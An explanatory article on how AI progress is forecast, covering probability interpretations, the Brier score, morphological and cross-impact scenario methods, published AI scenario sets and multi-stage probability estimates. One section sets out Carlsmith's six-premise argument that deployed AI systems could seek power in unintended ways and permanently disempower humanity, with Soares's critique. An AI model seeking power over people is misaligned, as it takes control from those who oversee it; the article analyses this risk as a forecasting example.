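# Forecasting long-run AI progress: why likely futures are harder to identify than possible ones

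## What is a forecast of AI progress, and how is it checked?

AI forecasting means predicting what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, by when, and how they will affect work, science and security. Forecasters survey AI researchers, run forecasting tournaments, extend measured trends and build models of what drives progress. Governments, companies and AI laboratories consult the results when they decide how much to spend, what to regulate and which dangers to prepare for. The field's terms come from futures studies, weather forecasting and the philosophy of probability, and people often use them loosely. A future in which "most office work is automated by 2045" can illustrate most of these terms.

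### From possible to probable

A future is possible if it contradicts neither itself nor anything already known. The office-work future is possible in this sense, since no law of nature prevents software from doing bookkeeping, and software has been taking over parts of it for decades. But it is also possible that AI progress stalls in 2030 and offices stay much as they are now, or that governments forbid the automation of clerical jobs.

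A possible future is plausible only if there is enough evidence for it to be worth taking seriously, though authors disagree on how much is enough. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged how AI models handled text-based work tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% of the time by the third quarter of 2025. These results support the office-work future, though a job involves more than a set of separate tasks. The worker survey in *One in five workers delegate work to AI*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, suggests that people and AI are dividing tasks between them rather than that AI is automating whole jobs.

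Calling the office-work future probable is a stronger claim, because it means that future is likely to happen. Saying how likely requires a probability between 0 and 1, and the evidence above doesn't include one. A model's 70% success rate on tasks doesn't mean the office-work future has a 70% chance of happening. To estimate that chance, a forecaster has to weigh the office-work future against all the futures that would exclude it, including the stall and the ban.

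The standard picture of alternative futures in futures studies is a cone that starts at the present and widens with time. Probable futures lie near the axis, plausible ones around them, and merely possible ones further out. Charles Taylor wrote of a "cone of plausibility" in 1990, and Hancock and Bezold published a version of the cone in 1994. *The Futures Cone, use and history* (Voros, 2017) traces this lineage and adds further classes, including "preposterous" futures that people refuse even to discuss. Voros uses "possible" more broadly than the definition above, to include futures that would need knowledge nobody has yet, such as warp drive. He also treats every class as a judgment made today, which can change. The Moon landing, for example, went from preposterous to projected and then became history. The cone places some futures nearer the axis than others but gives no number for the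 difference.

### Scenarios, projections and forecasts

A scenario describes a course of events, with or without a probability attached. In one scenario for the office-work future, an insurer hands its claims department to AI agents in 2031, its costs fall, competitors copy it, and by the 2040s few firms employ clerks. The story is coherent, but a reader cannot tell from it whether the writer expects these events or only wants people to think them through.

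A projection extends a trend or a model into the future. Mertens and colleagues, for example, project that if recent trends persist, leading language models will complete most text-based tasks at minimally sufficient quality with 88% to 97% success by 2030. Those percentages are success rates on tasks, not the probability that the trends will persist. A projection becomes a forecast only when someone also states how likely the trends are to persist.

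A forecast is a checkable claim about the future that includes a probability, a range or a date. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting surveys and tournaments, asked when an AI model would reach 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave a 50% probability to 2030 or earlier. The corresponding year was 2028 for the median superforecaster (a generalist selected for an accurate record on short-term questions) and 2037 for the median member of the public. These forecasts can be checked against an existing benchmark maintained by the evaluation organisation METR.

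A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome on the assumption that something else happens: "if spending on AI keeps growing, there is a 60% chance that most office work is automated by 2045". Should spending stop growing, the forecast is neither right nor wrong. It lapses. To get an unconditional number, the forecaster needs two more: the chance that spending does keep growing, say 70%, and the chance of the outcome if it does not, say 20%. Then

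$$0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.48.$$

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, describes a pilot study that asked whether AI could soon advance as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Superforecasters put the probability at 8%, and at 18% if AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long research projects. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call for more conditional forecasts like this in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the policy research organisation RAND. They point out that an official who is given only a 20% chance learns little about whether any action would change it.

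### The probability of something that happens once

It may seem odd to give the office-work future a probability at all, because 2045 will happen only once and nobody can rerun it to count how often offices end up empty.

What a forecast means depends on what a probability is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistics* distinguishes physical probability, which is a frequency or propensity in the world, from epistemic probability, which is a degree of belief or support. If probabilities are frequencies, a one-off event has none, which Wikipedia's *Probability interpretations* lists as a difference between the frequentist and subjective views. Forecasts of AI progress use the epistemic reading. Arbital's *Interpretations of "probability"* illustrates it with a coin that someone has flipped and covered with a hand. The coin already shows heads or tails, and "50%" describes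 the ignorance of the person looking at the hand, who would bet on heads at even odds. Similarly, a person who gives the office-work future a 70% probability should be willing to pay up to 70 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it comes about.

Degrees of belief still have to be consistent with one another. Someone who gives the office-work future a 70% chance must give a 30% chance to its not happening, and cannot think it more likely to happen by 2040 than by 2045. New evidence should also change these probabilities, and the same encyclopedia's *Interpretations of Probability* notes that philosophers model learning as this kind of updating. But one person can hold 20% and another 70% without either being inconsistent, and only outcomes can show which of them to trust.

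### Resolution, calibration and the Brier score

The first step in checking a forecast is to resolve it, which means deciding whether the event happened, using criteria the forecasters fixed beforehand. Without such criteria, people in 2045 would disagree about whether "most office work is automated." For example, they could dispute whether a letter counts as automated if AI drafts it and a clerk reads it before sending it. Workers in Epoch AI's survey already keep about two-thirds of AI outputs with at most minor edits, so the answer would greatly change how much work counts as automated. Usable criteria would list the occupations, set the share of their tasks that software must finish without a person checking each one, and name the statistics used to decide.

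The rule also determines what the number means. In its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what share of their fellow panelists would pick a "rapid" scenario in 2030 as the closest match to the actual state of AI. The average answer was 23%. The institute's report first presented this as an ordinary probability, then went back to the wording of the question after criticism recounted in a comment under *Introducing LEAP* on the Effective Altruism Forum. The two readings are very different, because an expert could be certain that 23% of the panel will pick "rapid", and therefore certain that the scenario will fall short of a majority.

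Once enough forecasts have resolved, we can check a forecaster's calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About 70% of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gave a 70% chance will happen. Forecasts of dates can be tested in a similar way. If a forecaster gives a date by which each of many milestones (defined achievements whose arrival can be dated) has a 50% chance of arriving, about half the milestones should arrive by their dates.

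Calibration alone comes cheap. On a set of questions of which half turn out "yes", a forecaster who answers 50% every time is perfectly calibrated and has told nobody anything. A measure that also rewards telling the events apart came from meteorology. When Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau published *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), meteorologists had been arguing for more than half a century about how to grade forecasts, partly because they could not agree on a scale of goodness. The Brier score is the mean squared gap between the forecast probabilities $p_i$ and the outcomes $x_i$, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not:

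$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - x_i)^2.$$

Lower is better. A 70% forecast scores $(0.7-1)^2 = 0.09$ if the event happens and $(0.7-0)^2 = 0.49$ if it does not. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Suppose now that a forecaster faces many events of a kind that happens 70% of the time:

| Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it does not | Average score |
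|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

If events happen with frequency $q$ and the forecaster always says $p$, the average score is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, which is lowest, and therefore best, at $p = q$. For events that happen 70% of the time, the best forecast is therefore 70%, and an overconfident forecast of 90% scores no better on average than an uninformative 50%.

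The table also shows why a single outcome cannot refute a 70% forecast. If offices are still full of clerks in 2045, a forecaster who said 70% gets 0.49, a bad score, but can fairly reply that three in ten such forecasts should fail. A single outcome can still help compare two forecasters. If the predicted future does arrive, the person who said 70% gave it 3.5 times the probability that the person who said 20% did, which is weak evidence in favour of the first person.

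Bad luck becomes a less plausible excuse when there are many forecasts. If a forecaster gives each of twenty independent events a 70% chance, and those probabilities are right, about fourteen should happen. The chance that seven or fewer happen is about 0.13%, so if that occurs, it is far more reasonable to blame the forecaster than bad luck. But AI milestones tend not to be independent. A single jump in capability can bring a dozen of them early, so twenty questions about the same year's models may amount to only a handful of separate tests.

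### Capability, deployment and effect

Two people can give dates fifteen years apart without disagreeing, if they are dating different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it begins to have measurable effects on productivity, jobs or security. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. So a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be right. The lag may be shorter for AI, since software spreads over the internet and doesn't require new factory floors. ChatGPT, for example, reached 100 million users within two months of its launch.

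The probability that office work will be automated by a given date depends on whether "automated" means that AI could do the work or that it actually does. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. He separately estimates a 50% chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge work less than ten years after AGI arrives. His 75% figure for 2045 therefore covers only AI's ability to do the work, and the probability that AI is doing it by then must be lower. The chance of AGI by 2034 followed by a gap of under ten years is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, if the two are independent, and other combinations of dates add to that.

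Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is broadly a system that does most intellectual work at human level or better, but each forecast defines it differently. Sarma and colleagues define it as systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level, which is close to Alexander's definition without his 90% figure. Even a shared definition is of little use without a resolution rule, which determines whether the forecast event has happened. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report from October 2026, describes a poll that gave 103 researchers one definition of AGI. 22.3% of them said it already exists, and 3.9% said it can never be built. The poll is small, so its percentages deserve little weight, but people who disagree about whether an event has happened can hardly score forecasts of it.

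Surveys of AI researchers use two terms with more exact definitions. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) say that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when, for every occupation, people could build machines that carry it out better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions exclude work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and both come with the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". Sarma and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability. FAOL differs from HLMI because it concerns whole occupations instead of tasks.

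The two dates are further apart than this would lead one to expect. In the latest survey by AI Impacts, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the 50% dates were 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Differences in the questions may partly explain the gap. In the 2023 survey that Grace and colleagues describe, the HLMI question required respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", which makes the answer a conditional forecast. The FAOL question had no such condition.

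Forecasts that use the label HLMI can also mean different things by it. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* defines it as AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. A system that met this definition but could not wire a house would not meet the definition that Grace and colleagues use.

Feasibility is also hard to check. Grace and colleagues count a single task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in less than a year, if it chose to. If no laboratory chooses to, the forecast may come true without anyone being able to confirm it.

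## How are possible futures enumerated?

A stall in AI progress and a ban on automating clerical jobs are only two alternatives to the office-work future, and anyone could name dozens more. Futures researchers have methods for listing the alternatives systematically and cutting the list to a usable length.

### Combining dimensions

The astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed the best-known of these methods, morphological analysis, in the 1940s. Instead of thinking up whole futures one at a time, the analyst chooses the dimensions along which futures can differ and lists a few values for each. A future is then one value from every dimension. For office work in 2045, five dimensions with three values each might look like this:

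| Dimension | First value | Second value | Third value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI capability | about today's level | matches most office workers | exceeds experts at every cognitive task |
| Who has the best models | one company | a few companies | anyone, through open models |
| Office work done by AI | little | about half | nearly all |
| Law | no special rules | a person must approve AI's work | ban on automating clerical jobs |
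| Relations between major powers | cooperation | rivalry | war |

Five dimensions with three values each give $3^5 = 243$ combinations. Many of them make no sense. For example, a ban on automating clerical jobs is hardly compatible with AI doing nearly all office work. Instead of reading all 243 combinations, the analyst judges which pairs of values are compatible. The five dimensions form ten pairs, each with nine pairs of values, so there are 90 pairs of values to judge. Excluding one rules out every combination that contains it, which is $3^3 = 27$ combinations because the other three dimensions can take any value.

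Two exclusions can remove some of the same combinations. Suppose the analyst also decides that AI at today's level could not do nearly all office work. Nine combinations contain both this pair and the earlier one, so the two exclusions together remove 45 and leave 198.

That's still far too many to use, but the number falls quickly as the analyst excludes more pairs. Each combination contains ten pairs and is dropped if any one of them is excluded. If the excluded pairs were scattered at random, excluding 9 of the 90 would leave about 80 combinations on average, and excluding 27 would leave about five. Two analysts who disagree about a fifth of the pairs could therefore end up with lists of very different lengths.

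A sixth dimension with three values would raise the number of combinations to 729, but the number of pairs only to 135. An analyst can therefore still judge every pair when there are too many combinations to read. However, checking only pairs can miss conflicts among three values. AI that exceeds experts at everything could do little office work if the law forbade it, and a country with no special rules could have little automation if AI were weak. But if AI exceeds experts, the law allows its use and offices still barely use it, that future needs an explanation, which the analyst would not notice by checking each pair separately.

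### From hundreds to a handful

Cross-impact balance analysis, which Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle introduced in 2006, deals with such joint effects. The analyst scores how strongly each value promotes or hinders each value of the other dimensions, often on a scale from −3 to +3. Take the combination in which AI matches most office workers, a few companies have the best models, AI does nearly all office work, a person must approve its work, and the major powers are rivals. With invented scores, the test for the office-work dimension looks like this:

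| Influence on office work done by AI | Little | About half | Nearly all |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI matches most office workers | −2 | +1 | +1 |
| A few companies have the best models | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A person must approve AI's work | 0 | +2 | −2 |
| Major powers are rivals | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Total | −3 | +3 | 0 |

The other four conditions favour "about half" over "nearly all", so the combination fails, even though no two of its conditions contradict each other. If the analyst swaps in "about half", the new combination passes this test, but it must also pass the same test for each of the other four dimensions. The analyst needs 180 scores, twice the number of pairs, because each member of a pair can influence the other. A computer can then check all 243 combinations, and typically only a few pass. The parts of these futures support one another, but the futures may still be unlikely, because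 a future can be stable once it exists and yet have little chance of coming about.

The two-axis method is quicker. It descends from the scenario work that Pierre Wack led at the oil company Shell in the 1970s, and planners know it as Intuitive Logics. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) describes its eight stages. Planners choose a question, list the forces that bear on it, and group these into clusters linked by cause and effect. For each cluster, they write down the two most extreme outcomes that seem plausible. They then rank the clusters by uncertainty and by impact on the question, and keep the top two as axes. Crossing the axes gives four combinations of outcomes, which the planners label and then turn into stories.

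With the dimensions above, a team might pick capability and law as its axes and write four stories instead of considering all 243 combinations. For the other three dimensions, the writers choose values that suit each story, without systematically comparing the alternatives. Five dimensions allow ten different pairs of axes, so two teams could start from the same table and write four stories each without sharing an axis.

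### How AI scenario sets were built

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, developed in 2023 and published in 2025, used expert workshops and morphological analysis. Drawing on insights from more than 70 experts, the team chose five uncertainties: capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. Each had two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. Testing every outcome against every other reduced these to 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative, so a likely combination could be dropped because it resembled another.

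The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) replaced this set in June 2026. It has six uncertainties because the office now treats job losses separately from adoption. Each is scored from 1 to 5, which allows 15,625 combinations, and the office again developed five scenarios from these. It added one of them, "Augmented Growth", in which the economy booms and people stay involved in most tasks, to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities.

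The office put the likelihood of each scenario outside the scope of its work, but its key findings include some judgments of likelihood. For example, it expects a few companies to continue to dominate the most advanced AI up to 2030. In the "Open Frontier" scenario, however, many companies and countries compete at the frontier by then. A reader can infer that the office considers at least this part of the scenario unlikely, but not how unlikely.

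In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) use a more elaborate version of the same procedure to produce five scenarios. Their think tank, the Centre for Future Generations, began with 25 candidate dimensions and kept nine that it considered reasonably independent, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold and whether countries agree on a binding safety treaty. Each was either true or false, which gives $2^9 = 512$ combinations. The team ruled out certain pairs and triplets of values, grouped the remaining combinations into about ten types of future, and revised these with the help of 20 experts.

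Some of the exclusions had little to do with consistency. The team ruled out an escalating US-China race for AI supremacy without AI that greatly speeds up AI research, because without it AI "would likely not escalate as a national security priority". That is a claim about likelihood, since governments could start such a race because they expect the faster research to come later. With yes-or-no dimensions, excluding one such pair removes 128 combinations, a quarter of the total. The team also left out futures with powerful open models and no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because futures with misuse matter more for policy. Counting scenarios would therefore overstate the danger of misuse.

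Exclusions are also easy to get wrong. The Centre for Future Generations defines a "narrow" American lead over China as less than a year when it lists its dimensions, but as at least a year when it explains why it excluded one triplet. The exclusion removes a different set of 64 combinations under each definition. The team considered assigning likelihoods to its scenarios but decided against it, preferring that policymakers think through each future and the decisions that could lead to it.

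*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), starts with four scenarios based on pace, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It describes each scenario on nine five-level scales of ability, including language, creativity and robotics, where level 5 is roughly human level. Because abilities may not advance together, it adds two variants of each scenario. In "Forgetful AI", for example, progress continues but systems remain poor at learning from experience. The scales allow almost two million combinations of levels. The four scenarios and seven of the variants cover eleven of these, and the eighth variant, superintelligence, goes beyond the top of most of the scales.

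Hobbs and colleagues give arguments for and against the plausibility of each trajectory, and pair each with a precedent from another technology. They compare the stall to the speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off around 1960, and the acceleration to the collapse in the cost of DNA sequencing. They assign no probabilities and say that their list is not exhaustive. The experts they consulted mostly expected something between "Progress Slows" and "Progress Continues". This informal ranking is hard to use because the other two trajectories could have a combined probability of 5% or 40%.

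The stall scenario also shows how a future can stop being possible. In it, the best systems of mid-2030 closely resemble those of 2025 and can complete, at least half the time, software tasks that take a human expert four hours. But the Government Office for Science cites a METR measurement of about 12 hours in February 2026, the month the OECD paper appeared. The benchmark covers well-structured software tasks, so it is weak evidence about robotics or social skills. AI progress could also stall at a higher level, and Hobbs and colleagues mention a possible plateau after 2027. For software, however, systems have already passed the four-hour level, so a stall there is no longer possible. The new UK set contains no such stall, since even its lowest capability score represents systems substantially better than those of 2026.

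Convergence Analysis, a research organisation that studies AI scenarios, has proposed that AI governance researchers plan with sets like these because forecasts of AI are so unreliable. Researchers would test a strategy, such as a new regulation, against several plausible futures. The organisation says they can work through the combinations by hand for at most four to six dimensions, and it reviews existing work near and beyond that limit.

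Hua and Belfield studied whether EU competition law would remain enforceable as AI develops. They examined each dimension separately rather than all 486 combinations. This saves work but can hide effects that depend on two dimensions at once. For example, someone might prefer AGI in twenty years to AGI in five, and also prefer that making AI safe turns out to be easy. But if safety is easy, they might prefer the shorter wait, because the benefits could come sooner at little risk.

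Kilian and colleagues enumerated far more futures, using 14 dimensions with 47 values in total to produce 15,116,544 combinations. They surveyed experts on each dimension and used a computer to find four scenarios that captured clusters in the answers. Convergence Analysis points out that these scenarios are only as reliable as the expert forecasts behind them. Kilian and colleagues therefore still relied on opinions about likelihood to choose which futures to present.

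Convergence Analysis gives no probabilities for its example scenarios, but it acknowledges that planners will eventually want some. An ideal strategy would work in every future, but most will work in some and fail in others, so planners will have to decide which futures are more likely.

### What counts as plausible

All of these teams describe their scenarios as plausible, which is a broad term. Scenario planners have often treated plausibility as an alternative to probability, and they split into different schools partly over which to use.

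Wiek, Keeler and colleagues (2013), in *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, call a scenario sufficiently plausible if there is enough evidence to consider it "occurrable". They propose a set of indications for judging this and try them out on scenarios for Phoenix, Arizona. Hobbs and colleagues apply a weaker standard when they keep all their trajectories because the evidence is insufficient to discount any of them. The difference matters most for unprecedented futures, such as Hobbs and colleagues' variant in which AI surpasses the most capable humans at most or all tasks by 2030. That variant easily meets the weaker standard because it is hard to rule out. Whether it meets the stronger one depends on what someone accepts as evidence for an event with no precedent.

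Researchers also disagree about whether plausibility differs from probability, and Derbyshire and colleagues review both sides. One view is that plausible futures include all the probable ones and more, so planners who think in terms of plausibility will consider a wider range. The opposing view is that people call a future plausible when it fits what has happened before, which is also how they often judge probability. If so, asking planners for plausible futures instead of probable ones would not widen the range they consider.

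To test this, Derbyshire and colleagues recruited 264 graduates online and showed them diagrams of the forces that drive COVID-19 deaths and UK house prices. Each participant saw the current figure and gave a high and a low value for a date up to a year later. One group gave "probable" values, another "plausible" and a third "surprising". For house prices, the average gap between the high and low values was about £76,000 for "probable", £91,000 for "plausible" and £193,000 for "surprising".

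Asking for "plausible" rather than "probable" values may lead people to consider a slightly wider range. The difference was barely statistically significant for house prices ($p = 0.039$ on a one-sided test) and not significant for COVID-19 deaths. Asking for "surprising" values had a much larger effect for house prices. The COVID-19 evidence for this effect is weaker because it comes from participants who saw a simple diagram, a few of whom gave enormous numbers. Among those who saw a complex diagram, the "plausible" ranges were slightly wider than the "surprising" ones.

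The participants worked alone for about twenty minutes and were not experts in either subject, so experienced planners working together might behave differently. But if planners also use the two words almost interchangeably, a team that removes "implausible" combinations is mostly removing those it finds improbable. The team has then made a probability judgment without writing down a number that anyone could check.

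### Why a complete list is hard to make

Adding a possible future to a list takes one sentence. A complete list is also easy to make if its entries are very broad. For example, "software does most office work by 2045" and "software does not do most office work by 2045" cover every case. It is harder to make a list that is both complete and detailed enough to plan with, because the list must include every value that will turn out to matter on each dimension along which the futures differ.

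Erdil's essay for Epoch AI, *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025), cites a table of what AI could do that the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng published in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2016. The table omits question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics, which by 2025 were the abilities people most associated with AI. The omissions were not mistakes, because Ng was describing the AI of his time. But if an analyst had used his table as the list of values for "what AI will be able to do in 2025", none of the resulting combinations would have included a chatbot that writes software. Checking pairs more carefully would not have helped, since it can only remove futures from a list.

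A dimension can also rest on the wrong distinction. Erdil quotes an influential 2013 economics paper in which Frey and Osborne wrote that the tasks computers can perform depend on a programmer's ability to write rules for every contingency. An analyst who followed them would have sorted office tasks by how easily someone could write such rules. Language models then learned to do many tasks for which nobody had written such rules.

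Erdil suggests starting from what human brains can do. If a brain can perform a task, a physical system of about that size can perform it, whether or not any machine can do it yet. A list of human abilities made in 2016 would have included all five abilities missing from Ng's table. Such a list is a better starting point for the office-work future, which concerns work people already do. It would still leave out abilities no human has, and it doesn't show the order in which machines will gain the others.

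Gaps also remain after a systematic search. The Centre for Future Generations had worked through its 512 combinations and still assumed that an AI arms race between the US and China would end in acute conflict. Outside reviewers suggested that the two countries might settle into a long standoff, so the team wrote a second ending. None of its nine yes-or-no dimensions distinguished a war from a standoff, so both endings fit the same combinations.

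An analyst can make a list complete by adding "other" to every dimension. In the office-work example, each dimension then has four values, which gives $4^5 = 1{,}024$ combinations. Only the original 243 are fully described. The remaining 781, about three-quarters of the list, include at least one "other". Risk analysts have long used such a catch-all, but deciding how much probability to give it is a separate problem. Derbyshire and colleagues object that it gives little protection, because people who admit that some outcomes are missing from their list can still be surprised by them.

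## Why is it harder to say how likely a future is than to describe it?

To show that a future is possible, someone only has to describe it without contradicting themselves or anything already known. But giving it a probability means weighing it against every alternative, including those nobody has thought of, because the probabilities of all the futures must add up to 1.

Suppose a forecaster lists three futures for office work in 2045. She thinks the evidence supports widespread automation twice as strongly as a stall in AI progress, and four times as strongly as a legal ban, so she gives the three futures weights of 4, 2 and 1. To turn a weight into a probability, she divides it by the sum of all the weights:

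$$P(\text{automation}) = \frac{4}{4+2+1} \approx 57\%.$$

A colleague then suggests a future that wasn't on her list, in which AI does half of office work and clerks do the rest. She gives it a weight of 5. The probability of widespread automation drops to 4/12, or 33%, although she has learned nothing new about automation. Widespread automation is still twice as likely as the stall. She can therefore use an incomplete list to compare two futures on it, but not to work out the probability of either.

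Reducing the list to "widespread automation" and "no widespread automation" doesn't avoid the problem, because she still can't judge how likely the second is without thinking about the ways it could come about.

### Chains of steps

A detailed scenario comes true only if every event in it happens. A story in which an insurer hands its claims department to AI agents and competitors copy it might have ten steps. If the steps are independent and each has a 90% chance of happening, the whole story has a 35% chance ($0.9^{10}$). At 80% per step, the chance falls to 11%. People in experiments often overlook that a story can be unlikely even when each of its steps is likely.

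The steps of a real scenario are rarely independent. Suppose there is a three-in-four chance that conditions favour automation, because models keep improving and stay cheap. Each step then has a 95% chance in favourable conditions and 35% otherwise. Taken alone, each step still has an 80% chance, but the probability of all ten is now

$$0.75 \times 0.95^{10} + 0.25 \times 0.35^{10} \approx 45\%.$$

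This is four times the figure for independent steps. The first step's success is evidence that conditions are favourable, so the second step then has an 88% chance. The third has a 92% chance once the first two have happened, and the chances of later steps approach 95%. Multiplying the probabilities is still correct as long as each one assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

Alternative routes to the same outcome also raise its probability. Offices could automate without the insurer, for instance if a government did it first or new firms replaced the old ones. If five independent routes lead to the office-work future, and each is as likely as the ten-step story (11%), there is a 43% chance that at least one happens. A scenario can therefore be unlikely even when the outcome it illustrates is fairly likely.

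Both effects matter in a well-known dispute about AI risk. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the probability that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He divided the argument into six premises, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true:

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| Companies can afford to build AI that makes plans, understands power and outperforms the best humans at tasks such as research or strategy | 65% |
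| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe, which drastically reduces what humanity can achieve in the long run | 95% |

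The product of the six premises' probabilities is about 5%. Carlsmith treats this as a lower bound because a catastrophe could happen even if some of the six premises were false. For example, researchers might build such systems out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. In May 2022, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares thinks Carlsmith's figure is far too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he puts the probability at 77% and accuses Carlsmith of the "multiple-stage fallacy". People who want to look reasonably uncertain tend to give each premise a probability near 50%. With $n$ premises, this pushes the product towards $1/2^n$, which is 12.5% for three premises and 1.6% for six. The answer then depends mainly on how many premises the writer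 chose. Soares's example is the statistician Nate Silver, who divided Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into six stages. Trump got through all of them, and Soares suspects that in cases like this a common cause helps with every stage.

Carlsmith replied that some outcomes do require many things to go a certain way, such as being struck by lightning during a shark attack shortly after winning the lottery. He had also tested his estimate with a three-premise version of the argument, which gave 65% × 35% × 20%, again about 5%. If having more premises had lowered his original estimate, the shorter version should have given a higher one. The test is weak, though, because he chose the new probabilities after getting used to the old ones, as he admits.

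Soares's own estimate also depends on the number of premises. His 77% comes from the three-premise version (85% × 95% × 95%), and his quick answers to the six premises give 69%. That eight-point difference is small compared with the more than seventy points between him and Carlsmith, so most of their disagreement is about the premises themselves, especially how hard it is to build AI that won't seek power. Carlsmith did partly concede the point about dependence between the premises. He was considering raising his probability for the fifth premise, because a world in which AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage may well be one in which it can go further.

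Soares also points out that a writer can choose which outcome to present as depending on a chain of conditions. For example, humanity's survival might require at least twenty years to prepare, an easy technical problem and a competent research community. Multiplying illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these conditions gives survival a 22.5% chance. Carlsmith answered that humanity might survive without all three, an objection that also applies to his own six premises.

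As the title of the forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* indicates, listing alternative routes to an outcome can mislead in the opposite direction, by making the outcome seem too likely. If ten independent routes to disaster each have a 5% chance, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is about 40%. If the writer slightly overestimates each chance as 10%, the combined figure rises to about 65%.

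Breaking a forecast into steps can still be useful. Kaufman, in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, defends the practice because it makes forecasters think each step through and helps them avoid the planning fallacy, the habit of expecting plans to go more smoothly than they do. But the accuracy of the result depends on the probabilities given to each step. When Carlsmith tried low and high probabilities for his premises, their product ranged from about 1% to 40%. He also doubts his scenario because it feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he expects visions of this type to be wrong in general.

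### How the list divides the future

When forecasters have no evidence that favours one future over another, they may give all of them the same probability. This principle of indifference works for a die because its six faces are physically alike. Futures have no such natural units, so the probabilities depend on how the forecaster divides them.

If a forecaster gives equal weight to "stall", "steady progress" and "fast progress", fast progress gets 1/3. If she then splits fast progress into "fast because companies build bigger models" and "fast because AI automates AI research", and again weights every future equally, fast progress gets 1/2, because two of the four futures are fast. She could keep fast progress at 1/3 and give each version 1/6, but then she needs a reason to think the first list was the right one.

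The same thing happens with systematically generated lists. Five dimensions with three values each gave 243 combinations for office work in 2045, and 198 remained after two exclusions. AI does nearly all office work in 36 of these, or 18%. If the analyst splits "nearly all" according to whether the AI runs in the firm's own building or in a distant data centre, the 36 combinations become 72 and their share of the list rises to 31%, although the location of the computers has no bearing on how likely automation is.

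The number of scenarios in a published set is not a sound basis for inferring probabilities. The UK Government Office for Science added its "Augmented Growth" scenario to balance risks with opportunities. If every scenario were given equal probability, that editorial decision would have raised the estimated probability of an economic boom.

### Futures missing from the list

A catch-all such as "something else" completes the list, but the forecaster has to give it a probability too, and whatever it gets comes out of the other futures:

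| Future | No catch-all | 10% catch-all | 40% catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stall | 20% | 18% | 12% |
| Steady progress | 50% | 45% | 30% |
| Fast progress | 30% | 27% | 18% |
| Something else | 0% | 10% | 40% |

The table assumes that the catch-all reduces the probability of every listed future by the same proportion. If the missing futures resemble one of the listed futures, the catch-all might reduce that one's probability by more.

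A forecaster who lists possible futures will find it hard to say whether the chance of something not on the list happening is 10% or 40%. She could check how often earlier lists left out what later happened. Andrew Ng's 2016 table of AI abilities, for example, left out programming and image generation. But she would need many old lists about comparable questions, and few exist.

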